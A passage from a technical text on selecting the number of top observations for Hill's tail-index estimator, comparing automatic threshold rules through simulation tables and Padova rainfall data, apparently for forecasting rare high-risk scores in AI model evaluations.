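k = [ξ²(1 − ρ)² m^(−2ρ) / (−2ρβ²)]^(1/(1 − 2ρ))

Belzile and Davison print this formula without ξ², which is correct only if β is measured as a multiple of ξ.

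When ξ = 0.5 and A(t) = 0.5t^ρ, the formula reduces to k³ = 2m² for ρ = −1 and to k = 1.5√m for ρ = −0.5.

| ρ | m | Best k | Tail fraction | Standard error of H | Bias of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1,000 | 126 | 12.6% | 0.045 | 0.031 |
| −1 | 10,000 | 585 | 5.8% | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| −0.5 | 1,000 | 47 | 4.7% | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| −0.5 | 10,000 | 150 | 1.5% | 0.041 | 0.041 |

Without the ξ², the first entry would be 200 instead of 126. The best k always leaves some bias, and at ρ = −0.5 the bias is as large as the noise. A confidence interval that accounts only for noise is therefore too narrow even at the best k.

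Extra data also helps less when convergence is slow. At the best k, the error shrinks in proportion to m^(ρ/(1 − 2ρ)), so halving it takes 8 times as many queries when ρ = −1, 16 times as many when ρ = −0.5 and 128 times as many when ρ = −0.2.

Boucheron and Thomas estimated the best k by simulation, drawing 5,000 samples of 10,000 observations from each of several distributions, including the Fréchet, the power-law counterpart of the Gumbel.

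| Distribution | ξ | ρ | Best k out of 10,000 | Typical error at the best k, relative to ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet | 0.5 | −1 | 1,145 | 3.6% |
| Student's t, 2 degrees of freedom | 0.5 | −1 | 341 | 6.5% |
| Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom | 0.25 | −0.5 | 77 | 16% |
| Student's t, 10 degrees of freedom | 0.1 | −0.2 | 15 | 53% |

The best k ranges from 15 to 1,145 for samples of the same size. Knowing ρ would not be enough to choose k, since the first two distributions have the same ρ but their best k differs by a factor of more than three. The constant β matters too. For the Fréchet distribution, A(t) is about ξ/(2t), and the formula gives k = 928 instead of 1,145. The error curve is flat near its minimum, so by the formula, using 1,145 would raise the error by only about 2%.

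The last row is closest to the ten scores that Jones and colleagues used. Its tail converges so slowly that about 15 scores is the best choice, but even then the typical error is half the quantity being estimated.

In the example above, the best k for a forecast is close to the best k for estimating ξ. To forecast the one-in-100,000 score from 1,000 queries, the best k is about 130 for ρ = −1 and about 55 for ρ = −0.5, compared with 126 and 47 for estimating ξ. Belzile and Davison raise the objection that minimizing the error in ξ may be the wrong aim when the goal is a forecast, but they report that the approach is competitive in simulations. The same data can still have more than one best k, depending on the purpose of the estimate. Drees (2018), in *Extreme value analysis of actuarial risks*, points out that an insurer may find bias unacceptable in a premium but tolerate it in a risk measure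 if it makes the estimate less noisy.

An analyst with real scores does not know ξ, ρ or β. Estimating ρ and β requires another choice of k, and Drees describes this estimation as notoriously difficult at moderate sample sizes. Some automatic rules estimate ρ and β anyway, and others try to avoid needing them. With a Hill plot, the analyst chooses k by eye.

### Noise on the left, drift on the right

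Drees and colleagues prove that the middle part of a Hill plot is approximately

H ≈ ξ + ξW(k)/k + A(m/k)/(1 − ρ)

where W is a Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose standard deviation after k steps is √k. The middle term is the noise, with standard deviation ξ/√k, and the last is the bias.

At the left of the plot, k is small and the estimate is noisy. Its standard error is 32% of ξ at k = 10 and still 10% at k = 100. Toward the right, the noise shrinks and bias dominates, moving the estimate away from ξ in proportion to k^(−ρ), which is a straight line when ρ = −1. In between there may be a plateau where the noise is tolerable and the bias is still small, and the usual advice is to read off ξ there.

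The plateau is sometimes easy to find. Drees simulated 1,000 observations from a Fréchet distribution with ξ = 0.5, and the Hill plot is quite stable around k = 150. Drees and colleagues also show a clear Hill plot for real data on large fire-insurance claims in Denmark.

Drees also simulated 1,000 observations from a power law with an added logarithmic factor. The Hill plot for that sample goes from strong fluctuations directly into a steady rise. For this tail, the slope at the one-in-t level is 0.5 × (1 + 1/log t), which falls slowly toward 0.5. It is 0.61 at the one-in-100 level and still 0.54 at one in a million. The bias starts to dominate once k grows faster than (log m)², which is only 48 for 1,000 observations and 191 for a million. *Flexible Extreme Value Inference And Hill Plots* (2015) describes another slowly converging case, the "Hill horror" distribution, whose tail index is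 almost impossible to read from the plot.

Hill plots are hard to read partly because the horizontal axis is usually linear. In the example with ρ = −0.5 and m = 1,000, the standard error of H is below 0.1 once k passes 25, and the bias stays below 0.1 until k reaches 90. That useful range takes up only 6.5% of the width of an ordinary Hill plot, near the left edge, compared with 19% on a logarithmic axis.

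Drees and colleagues call the logarithmic version an altHill plot and credit the idea to C. Stărică. They compare the two plots by the share of each that lies close to the true ξ. When the second-order condition holds with ρ below zero, both shares shrink toward zero as the sample grows, but the ordinary plot's share shrinks much faster. In their example, a sample of 5,000 from a stable distribution with ξ = 5, the ordinary plot is mostly a long sloping line from which a reader can't confidently pick out the true value, and the logarithmic plot shows that value better.

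For an exact power law, the ordinary Hill plot is better than the one with a logarithmic axis, because the right-hand side of the plot is the most accurate part and a logarithmic axis compresses it. Drees and colleagues recommend drawing both plots, since nobody knows in advance which case applies.

### A power law, a Hall–Welsh tail and normal scores

The next table gives the average Hill estimate in evaluations of 1,000 queries for three kinds of score. In the first, exp(ψ) follows an exact power law with ξ = 0.5. The second is the Hall–Welsh example with ξ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.5. In the third, the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The last column shows how much a single estimate typically varies around the average in the power-law case.

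| k | Exact power law | Hall–Welsh | Normal scores | Standard error, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.02 |

For the power law, the analyst should use every score. In the Hall–Welsh column, the estimates rise with k. As k decreases, they approach the true value until k is so small that noise obscures the trend.

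The normal column looks similar but has a different limit. Normal scores make exp(ψ) lognormal, and a lognormal distribution has a tail index of 0. The Hill estimate can't reach zero because it is an average of positive amounts, and it approaches zero so slowly that it would still average 0.24 when computed from the top ten of 100,000 scores. The formula for the best k doesn't apply here either, since it assumes a positive ξ.

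A single normal sample can easily show a plateau. Between k = 20 and k = 50 the average estimate rises by 0.05, while the standard error at k = 20 is about 0.08, so in many samples the line will look flat around 0.4. An analyst who accepts that plateau and uses k = 50 will forecast, on average, a worst score of about 6.2 in a million queries, while the true one-in-a-million score is 4.75. This overshoot is more than twice the forecast formula's standard error of 0.64. At k = 10 the average overshoot is 0.7, which is less than one standard error.

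*Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) illustrates the same problem with Hill plots of 100 simulated lognormal samples, each of 10,000 observations. Their logarithms have a standard deviation of 2.8, so the average Hill estimate at k = 100 works out at 0.95, which would indicate an extremely heavy tail if taken at face value.

Hill estimates are always positive, which is also a problem for analysts who want to show that a tail is light. Zhou cites Kwa and colleagues (2024), who applied Hill's estimator and an adversarial search to two reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training. They concluded that the tails were light. No single Hill estimate could support this conclusion, but an estimate that kept falling toward zero as the threshold rose would be better evidence.

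In both the Hall–Welsh and the normal example, too large a k makes the forecast too high, which is the safer error. In the hypothetical model with σ = 0.3, too large a k makes the forecast too low. The average Hill estimate stays at 0.30 up to k = 100, then drops to 0.25 at k = 150 and 0.18 at k = 500. A Hill plot that bends down toward the right is therefore a sign that adding more scores would make the model look safer than it is.

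A developer who considers underestimates the worse error can also inflate H. *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (2026) studies how fast the probability of underestimating the tail can shrink as k grows. It proves that, among estimators that use the same top observations and don't depend on the observations' units, none can make this probability shrink faster than a rescaled Hill estimator does without more bias. For an exactly exponential tail and k = 100, multiplying H by 1.2 reduces the chance of an underestimate from about one half to about 4%. However, the resulting forecast is too high on average, and the inflation doesn't protect against a downward drift larger than 20%.

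### Why neighboring estimates agree

Neighboring estimates on a Hill plot mostly reuse the same scores, so their agreement along a smooth stretch is not independent confirmation. For example, H at k = 100 and H at k = 101 both use the top 100 scores.

The overlap has an exact form. Boucheron and Thomas write the Hill estimate as an average of k weighted gaps between consecutive scores:

H = (1/k) × [1·(ψ(1) − ψ(2)) + 2·(ψ(2) − ψ(3)) + … + k·(ψ(k) − ψ(k+1))]

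For an exponential tail, these weighted gaps are independent, and each has mean σ and standard deviation σ. Moving from k to k + 1 adds one gap to the average and keeps all the old ones. At k = 100, a step typically changes the estimate by about 1% of σ, although the estimate has a standard error of about 10% of σ. If the first 100 gaps average more than σ, the plotted line will stay too high over a wide range of k.

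The correlation between the estimates at j and k, where j < k, is √(j/k), which is 0.82 for 100 and 150. The difference between those two estimates has a standard deviation of only 0.058σ, while the estimate at k = 100 has a standard error of 0.1σ. The plot can therefore be flat from 100 to 150 even when both estimates are 10% off.

Because the correlation depends only on the ratio j/k, equal distances on a logarithmic axis correspond to equal correlations. On a linear axis, estimates a fixed distance apart become more correlated toward the right, so the line looks smoothest where the bias is usually largest.

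Belzile and Davison mention smoothing the plot with a moving window, which makes it easier to read but adds little information. For an exponential tail, the average of all the estimates from k to 2k has a standard error of 0.78σ/√k, which is larger than the 0.71σ/√k of the single estimate at 2k.

A better test of a plateau is to compare the change along it with the change that noise alone would produce, which is about H√(1/j − 1/k) when the Hill estimate is H and the tail grows from j to k observations. *Conditional Extreme Market Risk Forecasting from Intraday Return Curves* (2026) reports Hill estimates for a sample of 1,557 observations. Between tail fractions of 5% and 10% (78 and 156 observations), the estimate stays between 0.288 and 0.318. If the observations are independent, noise would typically produce a difference of 0.024, so a change of 0.03 is no evidence of drift. At fractions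 of 15% and above, the estimate drifts toward 0.418. This rise of 0.1 is clearly bias, since noise would produce a difference of only about 0.02 between 10% and 20%, and the paper keeps its tail fraction within the stable range. The test cannot show that the stable range is centered on the right value, because an error in the top 78 observations would affect every estimate in that range.

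## Automatic rules for choosing k, tested on simulated samples

An analyst can sometimes detect the bias introduced by a larger k by checking whether two Hill estimates differ by more than the expected noise. A program can make such comparisons for every k and return a single value, so that two analysts with the same scores get the same forecast. Most automatic rules aim for the k that minimizes the mean squared error of Hill's estimate of ξ. They differ mainly in how they detect bias, which an analyst can't observe without knowing ξ. In simulated data ξ is known, so researchers can measure how far each rule's k lies from the best one and how much the difference reduces accuracy.

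As with Hill's estimator itself, elicitation scores have to enter these rules as exp(ψ), which makes ξ equal to σ.

### Inserting an estimate of ρ

The most direct approach is to estimate ξ, ρ and β and insert the estimates into the optimal-k formula. Hall and Welsh proposed a rule of this kind in 1985. In its review of earlier work, *Adaptive tail index estimation* (Lederer, Sabourin and Taheri, 2025) notes that the k selected by this rule approaches the optimal k as the sample grows, provided the tail belongs to the Hall–Welsh class.

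The weak point is estimating ρ and β. Drees tried a version that fits a power law with an explicit correction term and then calculates the mean squared error from the fit. On two simulated samples of 1,000 observations, this gave a k that was far too large and produced considerable bias, while two rules that rely less on ρ gave reasonable values.

In the optimal-k formula, a wrong value of β can do more harm than a wrong value of ρ. In the earlier example with ξ = 0.5, ρ = −0.5 and m = 1,000, the best k is 47 and the typical error of H is 0.103. Using ρ = −1 instead gives k = 126 and a modestly larger error of 0.126. If ρ is right but β is estimated at a quarter of its true value, k rises to 190 and the error to 0.150. Several later rules therefore fix ρ at −1 and avoid estimating β.

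### Resampling the scores

The bootstrap estimates the error of a statistic by resampling the observed data with replacement. The ordinary bootstrap cannot find the best k because, as Drees explains, it does not capture the bias of Hill's estimator. In the hypothetical model with σ = 0.3, the Hill estimate at k = 500 averages 0.18. Resampled estimates would scatter around the observed value, which is close to 0.18. An analyst who compared them with that value would find a little noise and almost no bias.

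Danielsson, de Haan, Peng and de Vries (2001) solved this problem with the quantity M − 2H², where M is the average squared excess over the threshold and H is the average excess. For an exponential tail, this quantity should be close to zero whatever the value of ξ, so a systematic departure from zero indicates bias. In the hypothetical model at k = 500, M averages 0.086 and 2H² is about 0.065.

Their double bootstrap works as follows:

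1. Draw many resamples of a size m₁ smaller than m, and find the k that minimizes the average square of M − 2H². Call it r₁.
2. Repeat with resamples of size m₂ = m₁²/m, and call the result r₂.
3. Calculate r₁²/r₂ and multiply it by a correction that depends on ρ.

Using two sizes removes the need to know how fast the best k grows. If it grows like m^a, then r₁²/r₂ is proportional to (m₁²/m₂)^a, which equals m^a because m₁²/m₂ = m. With m = 1,000, m₁ = 500 and m₂ = 250, results of r₁ = 100 and r₂ = 63 would give 159. The best k for M − 2H² is larger than the best k for H by a factor of (1 − 1/ρ)^(2/(1 − 2ρ)), which is 1.59 for ρ = −1, so dividing 159 by 1.59 gives a final k of 100. *Regression estimator for the tail index* (Németh and Zempléni, 2018) prints this factor with an exponent half as large, which would give 126.

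An error in ρ now affects only the correction. According to Drees, the method gives reasonable results even with ρ fixed at a wrong value, but its performance depends crucially on m₁. Danielsson and colleagues suggest a heuristic for choosing m₁ that requires repeating the whole procedure for several values of m₁. Németh and Zempléni report long computing times and, for smaller samples, acceptable results only when ξ is above 0.5.

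That limit probably comes more from the usual test distributions than from ξ itself. Doubling every score doubles ξ without changing the k that the double bootstrap selects. In Student's t-distribution, however, a small ξ always comes with a ρ near zero, which makes any choice of k difficult.

### Enlarging k until the estimate changes

Sequential rules start with a small k and increase it until the Hill estimate differs from an earlier one by more than noise would explain. The version that Boucheron and Thomas used in their simulations starts at k = 30. It stops at the first k for which some earlier i satisfies

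|H(i) − H(k)| > r·H(i)/√i, with r = √(2.1 log log m)

and selects the k just before that. For m = 1,000, r is 2.01, so the rule tolerates a difference of about two standard errors of the earlier estimate. A much smaller r would fail even on an exact power law. The rule makes so many comparisons that the largest chance deviation grows like √(2 log log m), and it would often stop far too early.

The next table shows the results of applying the rule to the average Hill estimates in the hypothetical model, where the tail is exactly exponential for the top 100 of 1,000 scores.

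| k | Hill estimate | Tolerated difference | Lowest acceptable later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.300 | 0.110 | 0.190 |
| 50 | 0.300 | 0.085 | 0.215 |
| 100 | 0.300 | 0.060 | 0.240 |
| 150 | 0.250 | 0.041 | 0.209 |
| 200 | 0.225 | 0.032 | 0.193 |

The estimate at k = 150 is above every limit set by a smaller k, so the search continues. At k = 200 the estimate is 0.225, below the limit of 0.240 from k = 100, and the search stops. An analyst who checks only these five values would use k = 150, while one who checks every k would use 167.

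Both values of k are too large. With k = 167, the forecast elicitation probability for the one-in-a-million query is 0.48. The true value is 0.68, which is also the forecast at k = 100. The rule can detect the bias only after it has grown to about twice the noise, so it systematically selects too many scores.

Drees and Kaufmann (1998) use the same kind of search as an intermediate step. They set a much higher limit r, record the stopping point k(r), and repeat the search with the limit r^0.7. The combination

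C = [k(r^0.7)/k(r)^0.7]^(1/0.3)

no longer depends on r, because the stopping point is roughly proportional to a power of r. With ρ fixed at −1, the best k is then C·(2ξ²)^(1/3)/3, where a preliminary estimate replaces ξ. Drees and Boucheron and Thomas both print ξ instead of ξ² in this formula, which would make k 1.5 times too large at ξ = 0.3.

Boucheron and Thomas compared the two rules on 5,000 samples from each of twelve distributions. The table gives results for m = 1,000. The last two rows are for power laws whose index changes abruptly, from 1 to 1.5 for the top fifteenth of the distribution in one and from 1 to 1.25 for the top twenty-fifth in the other.

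| Distribution | Simple rule: k relative to best | Simple rule: error relative to best | Drees–Kaufmann: k relative to best | Drees–Kaufmann: error relative to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet, ξ = 0.5 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.03 |
| Student's t, 2 degrees of freedom | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Student's t, 10 degrees of freedom | 13.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
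| Log-gamma | 10.5 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| Index changes from 1 to 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| Index changes from 1 to 1.25 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

The simple rule roughly doubles the error on almost every distribution. On smooth tails, the Drees–Kaufmann rule comes within about 10 or 20% of the best possible error, even though it assumed ρ = −1 throughout while the true value ranged from 0 to −1. It loses its advantage when the tail changes abruptly. For the change from 1 to 1.25, its error relative to the best possible grows with the sample size, reaching 7.5 times at m = 10,000. The hypothetical model also has an abrupt change, and a developer can't rule one out if dangerous queries behave differently from ordinary ones.

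The Drees–Kaufmann rule also has more settings to get wrong. Across three Fréchet distributions with ξ = 0.2, 0.5 and 1, its k rises from 0.6 to 1.8 times the best value. The logarithms of observations from these distributions differ only by a constant factor, so the ratio should be the same in all three cases, as it is for the simple rule. A likely reason is that Boucheron and Thomas set r to 2m^(1/4), whereas Drees gives the recommended value as 2.5m^(1/4) times a preliminary estimate of ξ.

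No rule can match the best k on every tail without knowing ρ. Boucheron and Thomas give a short proof of Carpentier and Kim's result that, for any estimator, some tail makes the error larger than the best achievable rate by a factor of order (log log m)^(−ρ/(1 − 2ρ)). At ρ = −1 this factor increases by only 11% between a thousand observations and a million, so most of the losses in the table come from the particular rules rather than from this limit.

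### A guarantee for finite samples

Most theory about these rules describes what happens as m tends to infinity. Lederer and colleagues designed a sequential rule with a guarantee for finite samples. It starts from a bound on the error of Hill's estimate that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

|H(k) − ξ| ≤ ξV(k) + B(k)

V(k) accounts for the noise. It comes from the distribution of an average of k exponential variables, so the analyst can compute it without any information about the tail. B(k) accounts for the bias, and the analyst never has to estimate it. The proof requires only that B(k) does not decrease as k grows and that it goes to zero as k/m does.

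The rule examines a short grid of values, each about 10% larger than the one before. With m = 1,000 the grid has 72 values, and dividing δ by 72 makes the noise bound hold for all of them at once. The rule then selects the largest k on the grid for which every smaller j satisfies

|H(k) − H(j)| ≤ H(k) × [V(j) + 3V(k)]/[1 − 2V(k)]

The search starts only where V(k) falls below one half, since the denominator would otherwise be zero or negative.

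Let k* be the largest grid value at which the bias bound B is still no larger than the noise bound ξV. An analyst who knew k* could keep the error below 2ξV(k*). Lederer and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their rule's error is at most

6ξV(k*)/[1 − 6V(k*)]

provided V(k*) is below one sixth. For small V this is about three times the bound for an analyst who knows k*.

The theorem holds for independent observations from any tail with a power-law limit. It does not assume the second-order condition, so ρ need not exist. It also covers tails that violate the von Mises condition, a smoothness requirement that Boucheron and Thomas need for their guarantee. Their theorem also involves large constants, which they replaced with 2.1 log log m in the simulations. Lederer and colleagues instead prove their result for the formula they run. If the von Mises condition holds and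 the bias shrinks like a power of m/k, their error falls at the best possible rate, apart from a factor of √(log log m).

The guarantee is weak for an evaluation of 1,000 queries. Lederer and colleagues recommend δ = 0.9 because smaller values make the rule stop too late, but the theorem then guarantees only a 10% chance of success. At this δ, V(k) is about 2.7/√k. Even if the bias stayed below the noise bound up to k = 1,000, the error bound would be about 108% of ξ. For k* = 500, it would be about 280%.

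The wide tolerance also affects the choice of k. In the hypothetical model, it allows the estimates at k = 100 and k = 500 to differ by about 0.15. They differ by 0.12 on average, so the rule accepts k = 500, which gives a forecast of 0.23 instead of 0.68.

Lederer and colleagues compared their rule with the two earlier sequential rules on 500 samples from each of eleven distributions. The table shows some of their results for m = 1,000, converted to typical errors as a percentage of ξ.

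| Distribution | New rule | Simple sequential rule | Drees–Kaufmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-law limit, with gaps in the density | 13% | 21% | 27% |
| Fréchet, ξ = 1 | 80% | 14% | 34% |
| The same Fréchet, shifted by 10 | 56% | 38% | 25% |
| Stable, ξ = 0.67 | 87% | 11% | 15% |
| Stable, ξ = 0.503 | 50% | 61% | 103% |
| Power law with a logarithmic factor | 75% | 30% | 27% |
| Index changes from 1 to 1.5 | 32% | 28% | 31% |

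The new rule does best on the distribution with gaps, which violates the von Mises condition. It also has the smallest error on the stable distribution closest to the normal, where all three rules do badly. On the Fréchet distribution, one of the easiest cases, its error is almost six times that of the simple rule.

With 10,000 observations, the new rule compares far better with the other two, and its error on the stable distribution with ξ = 0.67 falls to 6%, the lowest of the three. The ranking for this distribution reverses between the two sample sizes, although Lederer and colleagues describe the conclusions at both sizes as almost similar. Even at the larger size, the new rule uses an average of 6,216 observations on the Fréchet distribution, where the best k is about 1,155. Its error there is 25%, compared with 8% for the simple rule and 5% for Drees–Kaufmann.

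The Drees–Kaufmann error of 34% at m = 1,000 is hard to reconcile with the earlier simulations by Boucheron and Thomas. They found the rule's error to be only 22% above the best possible error for the same distribution and sample size, which would put it near 10%. Both papers report the same settings, so an analyst should test any implementation of this rule on simulated data before relying on it.

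### Minimizing the distance to a fitted power law

*Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2009) proposed a rule that became popular in network science. For each threshold, the analyst fits a power law to the observations above it and computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions. The analyst then chooses the threshold with the smallest distance. The rule requires no estimate of ρ and assumes that the data closely follow a power law above some point.

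The distance measures how well the fitted curve matches the sample, not how accurately the analyst has estimated ξ. For an exact power law, where an analyst should use every observation, the distance typically falls in proportion to 1/√k, so it should be about twice as large for 250 observations as for 1,000. But it also varies a lot by chance, and in many samples a k much smaller than the sample size happens to give the closest fit. Drees, Janssen, Resnick and Wang (2020) found in *On a Minimum Distance Procedure for Threshold Selection in Tail Analysis* that the rule tends to set the threshold too high, which makes the estimate of ξ more variable than a Hill estimate with a well-chosen fixed k.

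A variant by Danielsson and colleagues (2016) instead minimizes the largest difference between an observation and its fitted quantile. Németh and Zempléni tested it in up to 30,000 simulations for each combination of ξ and m.

| True ξ | Average estimate, m = 500 | m = 2,000 | m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.448 | 0.446 | 0.448 |
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.855 | 0.856 |
| 2 | 1.628 | 1.634 | 1.590 |

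The estimates are 10 to 20% too low, and a sample twenty times larger doesn't help. The largest difference usually occurs among the few highest observations, whose values are the most spread out, so those observations largely determine k even in large samples. Németh and Zempléni prove that the bias vanishes if k grows without limit, but they acknowledge that the rule may not make k grow.

They correct the bias with a linear formula fitted to simulations. The corrected estimator works well for ξ between 0.5 and 4 but fails for lighter tails. With 1,000 observations and a true ξ of 0.33, its average estimate is 0.30 for the Fréchet distribution, 0.45 for Student's t and 0.49 for the generalized Pareto. A developer whose scores have σ near 0.3 would not know which of these cases applied.

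A related approach is to raise k until a statistical test rejects the power law. Drees warns that such tests are weak near the threshold, where each new observation is added, so the estimate may be badly biased before the test rejects.

### Trimming the lowest excesses

Bladt, Albrecher and Beirlant (2020), in *Threshold Selection and Trimming in Extremes*, keep the threshold fixed and vary how many of the scores above it enter the estimate. If a threshold leaves k excesses, the trimmed estimate from the b largest is

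T(b, k) = (average of the b largest excesses) / [1 + 1/(b + 1) + … + 1/k]

The denominator compensates for leaving out the smaller excesses. For an exponential tail, T is correct on average for every b, so a plot of T against b should be roughly flat.

The ten scores from the forecast worked by hand illustrate this. With the tenth score as the threshold, k is 9. The highest score exceeds the threshold by 0.81, and dividing that by 2.83 gives T(1, 9) = 0.29. The top three scores exceed it by an average of 0.60, and dividing that by 2.00 gives 0.30. Using all nine gives the ordinary Hill estimate, also 0.30.

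To choose k, the analyst calculates the variance of T(1, k), …, T(k, k) for each k and finds the k with the smallest variance. On average, this variance is approximately

0.503ξ²/k + f(ρ)A(m/k)²

where f is a known function. The mean squared error of Hill's estimator also has one term proportional to ξ²/k and one proportional to A². The values of k that minimize the two expressions therefore differ only by a factor that depends on ρ. With ρ fixed at −1, the analyst divides by 2.62 and never needs ξ or β.

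In simulations with 100 and 500 observations, Bladt and colleagues found that this rule compared well with an established rule by Guillou and Hall. Using −1 instead of the true ρ made little difference, except perhaps for Student's t with 10 degrees of freedom. Estimating ρ from the data did not improve the results.

The variance is erratic at small k, so Bladt and colleagues begin the search at a fifth of the sample. The rule then divides the result by 2.62, so the final k can never be below 7.6% of m, or 76 scores out of 1,000. If the dangerous part of the tail starts at the top 2%, the rule can't choose a k small enough to isolate it.

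Their example of 837 motor insurance claims shows the effect. When they search from k = 167 upward, they find the smallest variance at k = 222, which gives a final k of 85 and a tail index of 0.51. When they start at k = 4, the minimum moves to k = 38 and the final k drops to about 14. That is close to the top 20 claims, where experts had already suggested a different tail begins.

### Choosing a rule for 1,000 scores

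With 1,000 scores, the simple sequential rule is the safest of these starting points. It takes a few lines of code, has no parameter to estimate, and its error is about twice the best possible on a wide range of tails. Since it almost always selects too many scores, an analyst can treat its k as an upper limit and check whether the forecast changes at a half or a third of that value.

The Drees–Kaufmann rule and the trimmed rule, both with ρ fixed at −1, can serve as a check. The Drees–Kaufmann rule may be more accurate if the tail is smooth, and the trimmed rule is informative if the analyst tries more than one starting point for the search. The double bootstrap is also feasible at this sample size but takes more computation. The distance-minimizing rules, the rule of Lederer and colleagues, and rules that estimate β are poor choices for so few scores.

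Even a good rule leaves some arbitrariness, because a small change in k can shift the confidence interval around a Hill estimate by a full standard error. Wager (2012), in *Subsampling Extremes*, points this out and proposes a smoother estimator. Applied to elicitation scores, it takes the average highest score M(s) over all possible subsets of s queries and estimates ξ as

s × [M(s) − M(s − 1)]

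For an exponential tail, adding the s-th query raises the expected highest score by σ/s, so the formula recovers σ. A subset size of s corresponds to k = 2m/s in a Hill plot, so with m = 1,000 queries, subsets of 20 correspond to k = 100. The resulting curve is smooth enough to measure its slope. The rule chooses the k that minimizes the sum of the squared slope against log k and a noise penalty of ξ²/(2k), using the current estimate of ξ.

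Wager claims that the estimator is more stable than the best existing ones and leaves less room for tuning k toward a desired answer, but does not claim that it is more accurate. The rule can fail when most of the data come from outside the tail, so an analyst would first have to discard the clearly ordinary queries.

### The best k for a forecast

All these rules are designed to estimate the tail index accurately, but a developer needs an accurate forecast of the one-in-n score. That forecast depends on the tail's average slope between the threshold and the deployment level, which differs from the limiting slope ξ if the slope is still changing over that range.

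Normal scores are an extreme example, because a rule that correctly estimated a tail index of zero would forecast no increase beyond the threshold. With 1,000 scores and k = 10, its forecast for the one-in-100,000 query would be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, while the true value is 4.26. The average Hill estimate of 0.34 is far from the correct value of zero, but it gives a closer forecast of about 4.7.

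When ξ is positive, a somewhat larger k works better for shorter forecasts, because part of what counts as bias in the tail index is real slope just beyond the threshold, which a short forecast should include. In the Hall–Welsh example with ρ = −0.5 and m = 1,000, the best k is 47 for the tail index, 55 for the one-in-100,000 score and about 67 for the one-in-1,000 score. As the extrapolation gets longer, errors in the tail index dominate and the best k moves back toward 47. Drees proves a similar result for insurance premiums that depend on losses beyond most of the data. The relative error is the error of the tail index multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the distance extrapolated. If the tail index is zero and the analyst has to estimate it, the factor grows with the square of that logarithm.

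The best k also depends on the estimator. Drees considers tails whose quantiles include an added constant. The constant biases Hill's estimator but doesn't affect a generalized Pareto fit, which uses only the differences between scores and the threshold. With ξ = 0.3 and ρ = −1, the largest k that keeps the bias small is of order m^0.375 for Hill's estimator and m^0.667 for the generalized Pareto fit. At m = 1,000, these powers are about 13 and 100. A k chosen for Hill's estimator may also be wrong for the Gumbel-tail method, which fits a least-squares line that gives the top score more weight and so needs more scores for the same precision.

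## Padova rainfall: many threshold rules applied to one record

Nobody knows the true tail of real data, so a comparison of threshold rules depends largely on whether their forecasts agree. Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 procedures for choosing a threshold and applied most of them to daily rainfall in Padova, Italy. They used the 3,311 daily totals above 2 mm recorded in the months of July to September from 1878 to 2016.

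They forecast the 100-year level, which the wettest day of a summer exceeds with probability 1%. A Padova summer has about 24 such wet days, so roughly one wet day in 2,380 exceeds that level. In the notation for evaluations, m is 3,311, n is 2,380 and R is 0.72. The target therefore lies inside the range of the data and is much easier to forecast than one at R = 1,000.

### Plots and tests that allow any tail index

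Hill's estimator needs a positive tail index, but a generalized Pareto fit allows any sign. If that distribution holds above a threshold u, it also holds above every higher threshold v, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). When ξ is below 1, the average excess over v is

[σ + ξ(v − u)]/(1 − ξ)

which is a straight line in v. In a mean-excess plot, the analyst graphs the observed average excess against the threshold and looks for the point where the graph becomes straight. An exponential tail gives a flat line. For elicitation scores, this plot contains the same numbers as the Hill plot of exp(ψ), with the threshold on the horizontal axis instead of k.

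At Padova, a fit to the 663 highest totals implies an average excess of about 13 mm over a threshold of 13.6 mm and 16 mm over a threshold of 50 mm. Only about 40 totals exceed 50 mm, so the average excess there has a standard error of about 3 mm, as large as the rise. Belzile and Davison see the plot of average excess against threshold settling near 50 mm. An automatic version that fits weighted regression lines instead selects 13.6 mm, the lowest threshold they allowed, although its line lies below every plotted point for thresholds above 40 mm.

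A parameter-stability plot shows the fitted ξ and its confidence interval at each threshold. The analyst takes the lowest threshold above which ξ stays constant apart from noise. The Padova estimate rises from 0.08 with 663 totals to 0.24 with 100, but noise alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.10, so the plot gives no firm reason to reject the lowest threshold. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (Murphy, Tawn and Varty, 2023) shows the same weakness on 1,000 simulated values. These values follow a generalized Pareto distribution only above 1.0, but the plot appears to permit any threshold above 0.3.

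Another approach is to test the fit at each candidate threshold. *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (Bader, Yan and Zhang, 2016) applies stopping rules to the ordered tests to limit false rejections. Belzile and Davison object that the guarantee on false rejections requires independent p-values, whereas these tests reuse the same observations. But they found little distortion in practice, except with rounded data. Rounding changed how often the procedure selected the lowest threshold by about 57 percentage points, because the software compares rounded observations with unrounded simulations.

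### The quantile-discrepancy rule

Murphy and colleagues measure the fit in the units of the data. For each candidate threshold, their rule works as follows:

1. Resample the excesses with replacement and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the resample.
2. Compare the fitted quantiles with the resample's own quantiles at 500 equally spaced probabilities, and average the absolute differences.
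3. Repeat this 100 times and average the results.

The analyst then chooses the threshold with the smallest average. Resampling penalizes high thresholds, where the fit uses only a few excesses and so varies a lot between resamples. Without resampling, the rule gave higher and more variable thresholds.

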